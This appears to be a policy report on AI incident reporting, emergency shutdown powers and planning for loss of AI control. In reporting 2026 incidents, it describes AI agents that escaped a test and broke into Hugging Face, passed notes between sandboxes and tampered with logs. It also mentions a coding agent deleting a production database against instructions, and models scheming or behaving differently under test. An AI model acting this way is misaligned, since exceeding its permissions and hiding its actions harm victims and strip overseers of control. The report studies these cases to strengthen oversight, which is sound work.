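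The reporting rules help the wholesaler least. Every report in the table would go to a government, and none of the AI laws requires the developer to notify the business whose systems its agent broke into. If the agent had copied customers' personal data, ordinary data-breach laws might apply. As things stand, the clerk will still be blamed unless the developer chooses to tell the wholesaler what happened.

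### What officials can do with a report

Under California's SB 53, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The office must review each report, and it or the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law sets no deadline for the review and does not require the office to investigate or to follow up with the developer.

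The required contents would also be of little use to a responder. A developer could meet the requirements with one paragraph giving a date, a legal reason and a short description. Someone trying to stop an agent needs to know which addresses it used, which passwords it holds, which version of the model is involved and whether the activity is still going on. An official who receives only the minimum would have to ask the company for these details. Developers may file an amended report as they learn more, but none of the three states requires them to.

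New York will be better placed to make that phone call. Large developers there must file the names of three contacts, in case the first is unavailable, and must fund the new office that receives the reports. The Department of Financial Services also has relevant experience, because banks and insurers already have to notify it of cyber incidents within 72 hours. It will still need people who can read an AI agent's transcript and tell whether the model misbehaved on its own or was hijacked.

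In Illinois, the Attorney General also receives every report. This may speed up an investigation, but it means the company reports to the official who can sue it.

The Frontier Model Forum told NIST's May workshop that governments should avoid "assuming reporting mandates substitute for response capability". That warning applies to the state laws. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The New York State Senate adapted the sentence but kept only "monitor effectively", which is more realistic for both laws.

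Reports can still be very useful over a longer period. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list uses such as preventing repeats, finding new kinds of risk, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers set prices. Most of these uses depend on many reports reaching people outside the office that receives them. California's office must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. If officials interpret the law as they did for Hugging Face, California's first totals may include very few incidents.

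GovAI finds a similar weakness in Europe, where EU rules require neither an independent outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Officials may have learned a good deal from OpenAI's notice to the EU, but a rival running a similar test in August might have learned nothing from it.

### Should near-misses count?

GovAI's brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigation of the most serious cases, follow-up to check that developers fix what failed, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which would have helped Hugging Face in July.

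The argument for reporting near-misses is that they are much more common than accidents. Hoefer writes that an accident shows what failed once, while near-misses can show "what nearly fails repeatedly". Wei and Heim include near-misses in their working definition of an incident. One example is OpenAI's alert of 27 June that agents were passing notes between sandboxes, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. If the alert had been reported outside the company, a reader might have asked then why the run was continuing.

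The Frontier Model Forum wants near-miss reporting to stay voluntary because it fears that mandatory reports would bury the serious cases. Its members have already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how they implement and use the agreement. The agreement's threat category covers people gaining unauthorised access to a model or manipulating it, so an agent that misbehaves on its own doesn't clearly fit. Outsiders can't tell whether the June alert would have reached anyone under this agreement.

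The Forum's worry about volume is justified. If one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in Anthropic's search were a real near-miss, that one company would file more than 9,000 reports, which is more than a state office could read.

Developers could solve most of this problem by reporting each serious near-miss individually and giving only totals for the rest: how many times an agent tried to reach a forbidden server, how many attempts the filter stopped, and whether the number is rising. California already requires large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and they could send the totals with it. The state would have to define each category carefully, or the company with the best monitoring would look like the most dangerous one.

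### Candour, deadlines and the courtroom

A useful report describes what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that the same description would be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. In California's suit against OpenAI, for example, a frank report of the June alert would be an obvious exhibit.

The state laws do little to ease this fear. All three exempt incident reports from public records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors. But none bars the Attorney General from using a report as evidence, and New York's office must consider sending reports to the Attorney General. A careful lawyer will therefore edit a report before the developer submits it, and will likely cut the most informative sentence first.

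Short deadlines could lead developers to file inaccurate reports. The Forum warned the NIST workshop against timelines that leave no room for thorough analysis. OpenAI took five weeks to publish its full account of what happened in July, and an explanation written in 72 hours would probably have contained errors. A company that has to correct its report later may look as if it had lied.

This is a strong objection to requiring a complete explanation within three days, but it has little force against requiring a first notice. A developer can write "Our agents left a test on 8 July and entered another company's systems; we have stopped them and don't yet know why" without any analysis. The EU's code separates the stages, calling for a first report within days, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The American states allow amendments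 but ask the developer to explain in the first filing why the event legally qualifies, which forces developers to involve lawyers when the facts matter most. It would be better to collect the facts first and let the state decide how to classify the event.

The other way to address the fear of lawsuits is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports promptly and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed one in 2024, along with government funding to handle the reports. For a voluntary scheme, it suggested that developers pay a deposit at the start and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. GovAI now recommends piloting safe harbours.

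The Super Intelligence Force seems to have moved the same way. According to Emergent, it advised federal agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. This was a sharp reversal from the threat a month earlier that failures "will not be tolerated". But the advice is only a recommendation, so each agency decides whether to follow it, and it cannot bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A company that reports in month 11 may also be unsure whether it will still be protected after month 12.

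Congress has written firmer protection for reports of cyberattacks. Under CIRCIA, courts may not admit a company's mandatory report as evidence, and regulators may not base an enforcement action solely on what it contains. The underlying facts are not shielded, so a plaintiff can still demand the original logs and question the engineers. No AI reporting law in the table has an equivalent. Copying the provision into the state laws would protect companies that report candidly, though they could still be held liable for their conduct.

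Broader protection for developers who report is harder to defend. If reporting removed liability for the incident itself, a careless developer could run a dangerous test, report it and leave the victim to bear the loss. Aviation offers a workable limit. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded. An AI scheme could also require that the developer has already told whoever its agent harmed. In the cheese case, the wholesaler would then be told before the regulator.

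## Who can order a developer to restrict or shut down a model?

The offices that receive incident reports in California, New York and Illinois cannot order a large developer to stop running a model, though the states can seek a fine if it breaks their reporting rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes all three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

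Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had more power than American officials to order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. American officials have only older laws written for other problems, though several proposals would change that.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and its AI Office does the work. The powers follow a rough order:

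1. Ask. The AI Office can demand documents and information by a set date. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.
2. Test. If the documents don't settle whether the company complied, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. It must consult a board of member states first. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
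3. Require changes. The Commission can tell a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the market. To require risk reduction, it needs an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
4. Fine. At the 3% maximum, a company with €20 billion in worldwide sales would pay €600 million. Refusing to answer, to give access or to make the changes can each lead to a fine, and the company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

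Under the Act, the third step is a "request", but the threat of a fine makes it close to an order. The Commission cannot shut down a model itself, so a company willing to risk the fine could keep selling its model while it contested the request.

The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

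### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first case concerns agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms over the summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the case on 14 October. By 6 December, the Commission was still "currently assessing" replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Formal investigations could open before the end of December.

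Nearly five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, which took OpenAI's agents about three days, the Commission is still at the first step. That pace is normal for a regulator deciding whether a company broke the law, but it would be too slow to stop an agent.

Even if the Commission had acted faster, it might not have prevented the damage in July. Restricting or withdrawing a model affects customers in Europe, but an internal research model with no customers did most of the damage. Taking that model off the European market would not have stopped it from running in the data centre. The Commission could have asked OpenAI to stop that kind of test, but only after an evaluation.

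The companies may also have a legal defence. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these events. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which on a plain reading covers a cyber evaluation of an unreleased model.

One reply is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the escape involved Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which describes a planned field trial better than an escape. The other reply seems stronger. A company that sells a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks from its development as well as its use, and must keep it secure. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe in July, OpenAI still had these duties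 while the model was being tested.

The exemption argument is therefore strongest for the research model and weakest for anything already on sale. If the Commission loses the argument over the research model, its powers will not cover the models most likely to run with their safeguards off.

### What American officials could use today

No federal statute expressly lets an official order an American developer to stop running a model. In an emergency, lawyers would have to adapt one of the laws below.

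| Power | What it could reach | How fast | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, such as a foreign customer's access to a model | The same day, once the president declares an emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad; the Act exempts "informational materials" |
| Communications Act (1934), wartime section | Closing facilities for "wire communication", arguably including a data centre's connections | The same day, after a proclamation of war or a threat of war | Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs in wartime |
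| Defense Production Act (1950) | Putting government orders first in line for a company's computers | Days | It exists to get things made; Congress must renew much of it periodically |
| Export controls | Sending chips, technology or unpublished weights abroad, or sharing controlled technology with foreign staff | Immediately, by letter to one company | A test inside the United States isn't an export; published weights are generally exempt |
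| Procurement | The government's own use of a model | Days or weeks | Private customers can carry on |
| Search warrant | Servers that hold evidence of a crime | Hours | It covers named premises, and other copies keep running |
| Court injunction | Almost anything the defendant does | Hours, in an emergency | Somebody has to sue, and know whom to sue |

The emergency powers are less broad than they look when applied to an American company whose own model has malfunctioned. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under the 1977 Act, partly because the Act exempts informational materials. A developer could argue that this exemption also covers a model's answers. TikTok had a Chinese owner, so the government would have a weaker case against an American developer that lost control of a model during a test in California.

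The Commerce Department uses export controls often and can impose them quickly, but a developer could comply with all of them while its agents attacked a company in the United States.

Contracts probably give the White House more influence than any of these statutes do. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August the White House was working with AI companies on confidential safety measures while the companies pitched ideas for keeping their federal contracts. Lawmakers called the approach "ad-hoc". A company that wants government business may well stop a model if the White House asks. But outsiders can't check what the company agreed to, and a request carries little weight with a developer that doesn't need the business.

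A federal court is the best fit on paper because a temporary restraining order has a trigger, a decision-maker, a standard of evidence, a time limit and a way to contest it. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side if a sworn statement shows that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can usually extend it once.

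Hugging Face couldn't have sought an injunction before 20 July because it didn't yet know whom to sue. The federal anti-hacking law lets victims ask for one, but it covers only intentional unauthorized access, and OpenAI would have said that it never intended any. California sued OpenAI four months after the break-in. A judge could eventually order changes to the company's practices, which may prevent another incident but would come too late to stop one in progress.

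### The proposals of November 2026

Within two days in November, California's governor and three members of Congress proposed plans that include an emergency power. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for corporate risk managers, compares these plans with an updated federal bill called the FRONTIER Act. The table adds an unsigned policy paper. "Open" means the public summary doesn't settle the point.

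| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence, duration and appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | "An emergency" | The state; agency open | All open | Not law; legislation due to start in January 2027 |
| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" | The federal government; agency open | "Due process" promised; the rest open | Not law; an outline, with the bill's text still to come |
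| FRONTIER Act update | No shutdown power described | A new Office of AI Security would oversee developers | Not applicable | Not law |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | None; safeguards rise with a model's hazard level | Agencies set the levels, and federal examiners check compliance | No shutdown power, so no terms for one | A policy paper |

California's proposal is the most ambitious. The Governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for the state to set baseline standards for every AI company and to require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. This is a big shift for Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the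 largest models to be able to shut them down completely. His term ends in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Companies would also have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and this duty may do more good than the shutdown order itself. Rehearsing a shutdown might have revealed the running version that OpenAI overlooked in July, but a state official's order would not have.

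The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats and a Republican. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority". The trigger for that authority needs work. The danger behind OpenAI's June alert was serious in hindsight, but hardly anyone would have called it immediate. By the afternoon of 19 July the danger was both serious and immediate, and OpenAI began stopping the runs within hours.

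According to Bureau of AI, the FRONTIER Act update would add civil penalties for near-misses. It makes sense to penalize developers for hiding a near-miss, but a penalty for having one would give them a good reason to stop looking for near-misses.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) names no author, office or organisation, and its issuer is unconfirmed. A copy is on the website of the Washington Sun, a news outlet. The framework proposes a common hazard scale modelled on those for nuclear sites and biology laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies would publish the scale within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models. AI suppliers for high-risk military and intelligence work could face liability if they concealed serious risks.

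The paper wants examiners to "identify and address" risks, but it doesn't say what they may do if the company disagrees.

### Older bills and the fight over state law

Congress already had other versions, including a July bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* criticises Anthropic's own draft for making the Commerce Department effectively the only agency that could stop a model, and for applying only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake.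 None of the incidents disclosed over the summer came near that threshold.

None of these has become law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that AI bills, including kill-switch bills, were still in committee. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress convenes in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump can still veto the bills they pass.

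The main dispute is over whether federal law should override state AI laws, as the Senate draft would. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wants a single federal statute, arguing that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) also want Congress to act rather than the states, on the grounds that AI is central to national security and foreign relations. On the other side, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition letter asking senators for binding federal standards that leave states free to add their own. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors take the same position.

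The complaint about a patchwork of laws has some force for routine rules, since a developer might have to write three versions of one document. It has less force for an emergency stop. If California and the federal government can both halt a model, the likely downside is an occasional unnecessary halt. Restarting the model is harder if one government is satisfied and the other isn't, so a law should specify whose approval counts.

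### Microsoft's proposals

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for legislation that would establish the authority before a crisis and let officials use it in stages. They would first ask for more information, testing, safeguards or monitoring, and could set conditions on a model's use. If necessary, they could then restrict a developer's access to computing power or put the model under stronger public control. Governments would also have to test the most advanced models before release.

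Dangerous systems would have an "externally controlled safety brake", a tested way to pause, isolate or end unauthorised activity from outside the model. The brake and the legal authority depend on each other. Without a brake, an official with an order has to rely on reaching the developer's engineers.

Microsoft's proposal for response readiness treats reporting, response and information sharing separately, as the Frontier Model Forum does. Governments would set up coordinated intake for reports, secure channels, response protocols agreed with companies, continuity and recovery plans, exercises for severe incidents, and reviews afterwards. Few other proposals for new powers cover so much of what happens after someone issues an order. The summary doesn't name an agency or set a deadline for any of these measures.

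Microsoft has an interest here because it competes with the developers whose models would face the most testing. It also rents out the computing power that officials might restrict, so it would have to carry out some of these orders itself, and its willingness to do so deserves some weight.

### Should the powers exist before they are needed?

No published account from 2026 describes a developer that understood its agents were attacking somebody and refused to stop them. The delays happened because developers didn't notice or understand what their agents were doing. An emergency power is meant for a case that hasn't yet come to light, in which a developer knows about an attack and lets it continue, perhaps because it would lose a lead over a rival by stopping. Without a law granting that power, the government would have to improvise from the statutes in the table, and a court might overturn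 its order a week later.

False alarms are a serious objection. Suppose an official receives 1,000 alarming reports in a year and one describes a true emergency. If she recognises 95% of true emergencies and mistakes 1% of the other reports for emergencies, she will issue about 11 orders, and about ten will be wrong. Nobody can promise a much lower error rate, because this kind of event has so little history.

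That is tolerable if the usual order pauses one test for 24 hours, but not if it switches off a model that hospitals use to sort patient messages or a utility uses to balance its network. Ten needless shutdowns a year could hurt more people than the one emergency. The law should therefore make the narrowest effective order the default, which is possible because developers can already restrict users, tools or versions separately. It should also require the official to say what will happen to critical users, and let her withdraw everything at once if the model itself is attacking people.

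Abuse of a shutdown power is harder to prevent. Early in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. An official who could order a shutdown under vaguely defined conditions could punish a company much more severely. But the episode also shows that a government without that power will use whatever other powers it has, so leaving a shutdown power out of the law doesn't protect developers very well.

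Other dangerous industries have settled these questions. Under a 1977 law, a federal mine inspector who finds an "imminent danger" must immediately order people out of the affected area. The law defines the term as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can fix it. The order stands until an inspector finds that the danger has gone, but the mine's operator can ask an independent commission to overturn it. Appeals are quicker in aviation, where an airline or pilot has 48 hours to contest an emergency suspension and a separate board then has five days to decide whether there was an emergency.

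An AI version could borrow most of this. The trigger might be that an agent is active on systems it has no permission to use and the developer cannot show within an hour that it has stopped the agent. A named official would sign the order, which would expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, OpenAI could have received an order on the afternoon of 19 July if anyone in government had known there was an agent to stop.

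## What plans exist for an AI system outside human control?

An order to stop a model works only if the developer can still carry it out, as OpenAI could in July 2026. Loss of control means that nobody can stop the system, or can do so only at enormous cost. It has not happened, and researchers have done most of the public planning for it. Their proposals define it differently, and most cover only part of the response.

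### How bad does it have to get?

The EU's code of practice describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts wrote for governments, used a stricter definition, under which AI systems had to be operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

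Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, compared the two definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. One of their examples is a coding agent that deleted an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. Its user had failed to direct it reliably, so the EU code, read literally, covers the case, but the experts' definition does not, because regaining control was easy.

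To find out what researchers usually mean by the term, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and only 12 had enough detail for anyone to estimate what the disaster would cost. They then proposed three grades:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is cheap to stop. They do not count it as loss of control.
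- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. The other four belong here.

The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is a cost of $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted figure above which a 2011 US government assessment classed a cyberattack on data as a national event. On the logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points. The threshold scores 62, and Knight Capital's $440 million trading loss in 2012 would score 59. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, so the literature offers little help with events near the threshold.

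Stix and colleagues wanted the scale to measure both severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but they used the same dollar figure for both. Responders therefore can't use the scale to distinguish between some incidents that need different responses. For example, a ten-minute market crash can be very expensive but already over, while a model running for years on machines that nobody can find might do little damage but be impossible to stop.

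On this scale, the Hugging Face break-in was almost certainly a deviation. Stix and colleagues think some deviations could be early warnings of something worse, but they leave open how to recognise them. Responders can't know the final cost when an incident begins, so a plan that took effect only once costs reached $1.4 billion would start too late.

### Who would notice?

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked how the US government would find out that an AI system might escape human control. In their main scenario, a company's model already makes its AI research two to three times faster, and the next version makes it about ten times faster. Tests suggest the new model is close to being able to deceive its overseers. The company keeps using it because it fears a less careful rival will otherwise get ahead. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom to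 contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

Most of the paper's ten recommendations address a gap in that story. A government agency would regularly interview developers' staff to hear their concerns before an emergency. At least one hotline would have people trained to recognise an AI emergency. Inspectors would work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear power stations. A new preparedness unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. The government would also write plans for particular scenarios, choose the triggers that activate them, and hold drills.

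The interviews and the hotline are inexpensive and would also help with ordinary incidents. In November 2026 the White House was still discussing with companies how they should report incidents, so an alarmed employee would have much the same trouble today.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, covers the response from detection to containment. It finds no agreement on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, which warning signs matter most, or when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently when tested. The report recommends that developers write escalation protocols and train with them regularly, and that governments agree on a definition of loss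 of control and criteria for detecting it.

OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have had no such threshold in June 2026, when they let a suspicious run continue.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, among them scheming (covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate), manipulation and deception. These could become triggers, but a duty officer would need an observable event or a number for each. According to the institute's *Q&A* on the subject, control would probably be lost gradually rather than overnight. An alarm triggered only by sudden change could miss this, so someone also has to review at fixed intervals what new things the systems can do.

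RAND's companion piece is *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started* (Boudreaux et al., 2025). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes it as an argument for urgency and a first outline, mainly about the institutions and governance that a response would need. Starting there is sensible because a government can decide who is in charge long before it agrees on the warning signs.

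### Limiting what a system can reach

Stix and colleagues focus mostly on prevention. They recommend limiting three things that people already decide: where an organisation deploys a system, what tools and connections it gives the system (its "affordances"), and what the system may do with them (its "permissions"). They recommend this because researchers can't yet say which capabilities would cause a loss of control.

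Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to plan repairs. Water is critical infrastructure, so the company first checks whether a bad decision could spread to other systems. It then determines that the agent needs sensor readings and a calendar, but not the pump controls. Finally, it lets the agent read the sensors and propose repair dates for an engineer to approve. If the agent malfunctions, the company gets a bad repair schedule, but the water keeps running.

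The great advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on predicting the model's behaviour. Its weakness is that an agent that can operate the pumps saves more money than one that fills in a calendar, which creates pressure to grant wider access. Stix and colleagues expect that pressure to grow. They think society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They call every deployment from then on "a roll of the dice", since nobody can prove that a system will never malfunction.

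If each deployment has an independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* deployments is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 10,000 deployments, that is 63% if *p* is one in 10,000, and about 0.01% if *p* is one in 100 million. Stix and colleagues don't estimate *p*, so their argument shows that a disaster would eventually happen if deployments continued forever, but not whether it would take five years or several thousand.

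They advise holding off the danger in that state through testing, monitoring, tight controls and "easy-to-enact emergency response plans", but they don't write such a plan.

### Three questions that decide the response

Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, describes what a response to loss of control might contain. He uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...".

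His first level separates cases where regaining control is impossible from those where it is very costly. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless and only work done beforehand is worthwhile. He wants engineers to build in physical limits that software can't override, such as a way for staff to shut down a power station by hand. Officials do need a plan for cases where regaining control is very costly but possible.

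The second level classifies the event as accidental or adversarial. An event is adversarial if an AI system deliberately works against human control, and accidental if no system intends to. In an accidental event, for example, many agents may interact faster than people can follow and exhaust the money in a market before anyone can step in.

The third level matches measures to severity.

| Class | How far the measures go | If accidental | If adversarial |
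|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic off switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI tools built to counter the system |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on computing, networks or robots | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response |
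| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links | Shutting down power and production, accepting catastrophic side effects |

Every response in the summer of 2026 stayed within Class 0. One of Gruetzemacher's examples, published in May, closely resembles what followed. In it, an agent in a data centre exploits unknown software flaws on outside networks, the developer detects this and ends the run, and later tests stop or move somewhere more secure. He warns that even a Class 0 incident can do a lot of damage.

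Class 1 is a large step up from Class 0. A problem that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond two or three, so officials may have little chance to try a moderate response first. Gruetzemacher also acknowledges grey areas between the classes. Two officials could disagree about whether the restrictions an outage calls for are serious.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

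American stock markets show how an automatic circuit-breaker works. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, without anyone having to decide whether the fall is justified. The pause interrupts the chain of sellers reacting to other sellers and gives people time to assess the situation before trading resumes. Electricity grids and nuclear reactors have similar devices.

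Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers suit accidents because the harm comes from systems reacting to each other too quickly and stops once they are separated. The pause is short and easy to reverse, so occasional false alarms are tolerable and the trigger can be sensitive. He also wants the devices to fail safe, so that a broken circuit-breaker disconnects the systems. This suits a trading agent better than one that controls a ventilator, which would need a backup before anyone could install a circuit-breaker.

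Developers have begun to build shutdown procedures, the simplest kind of plan. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set itself the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". According to Axios, no single switch can turn off powerful AI because it runs across many computers, and companies are combining several layers of defence.

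An adversary is different because it adapts to the response. If a short pause ended in an automatic restart, the adversary would regain whatever it had lost. Gruetzemacher therefore borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, in which each step is more severe and needs more senior approval. Officials might isolate one system, then restrict a network, then shut down infrastructure, keeping each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. That makes escalation slow to reverse and more politically difficult to prepare than circuit-breakers, which resemble safety devices that regulators already accept.

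One weak point of the scheme is gradual dependence on AI, which Gruetzemacher counts as an accident. For example, power grid staff could lose the skills to run the grid themselves over many years. A circuit-breaker would not help, because it trips only on a sudden change. The grid operator needs trained people and regular practice without the AI.

Responders would also need to tell an accident from an adversary during an incident. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July resembled both, because they passed notes, as in an accident of coordination, and tampered with logs, as an adversary might. Gruetzemacher admits that his paper doesn't explain how responders would recognise the difference. They could postpone the question by using an automatic stop that works in both cases, and not restarting the system until somebody has ruled out an adversary.

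### Can officials act before they are sure?

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework but says a response "should still function effectively" when both work poorly. This can't be quite right for detection, because a circuit-breaker is a detector connected to a switch, and its designer has to decide what it measures and at what level it trips.

Responders often act without verification. AISI did so in July, when a mistake would have meant losing only some days of testing.

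RAND examined the question at a much larger scale in four two-hour exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025). Participants played the senior committee that advises the president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

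Before they knew the cause, the participants struggled to choose. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If an AI system had, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both. But they also identified "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the defences around critical infrastructure and military communications
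- isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised
- planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

They were much less sure that the government could carry out a larger shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to switch off only those. They wanted arrangements with the companies, some of them abroad, that make these systems. They also wanted playbooks for shutdowns and public messages, which they thought nobody had written.

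Some steps can be justified before there is proof of an emergency. Let *p* be the chance that the emergency is real, *D* the damage that a shutdown would prevent, and *C* the damage that the shutdown would cause. A shutdown makes sense on average when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, so officials' confidence that the emergency is real must be greater than *C*/*D*. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Damage it does (*C*) | Damage it prevents (*D*) | Confidence needed |
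|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one test | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| Cut off a cloud region | $2 billion | $10 billion | 20% |
| Shut down a national power grid | $500 billion | $600 billion | 83% |

Gruetzemacher suggests moving to a higher class once the incident's damage roughly equals the damage containment would cause. If the two are exactly equal (*C* = *D*), officials would need to be certain. In practice, they would have to wait until the threat was several times more damaging than containment, or have very good evidence.

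The rule also fails badly when the possible loss is extreme. If officials treat human extinction as an almost unlimited loss, *D* becomes so large that a rumour would justify cutting off the power. Gruetzemacher avoids this by requiring "extremely high-confidence verification" and the highest political approval for Class 2, though he concedes that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly. His claim that a response can work without verification therefore holds for Class 0 and the milder parts of Class 1, but his own conditions for Class 2 contradict it.

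The emergency-powers proposals in Congress and California have not yet settled whether any American official has the legal authority to order such steps.

### What recovery would cost

Containment stops the damage from growing but may leave its source in place. Gruetzemacher adds a step he calls threat neutralisation, in which responders remove the source before they lift the restrictions. After an accident, they might switch off whatever let the agents coordinate, then restart in a "safe mode" for checks. Neutralisation could take far longer if an adversary is behind the incident, and the restrictions do harm for as long as they stay in place.

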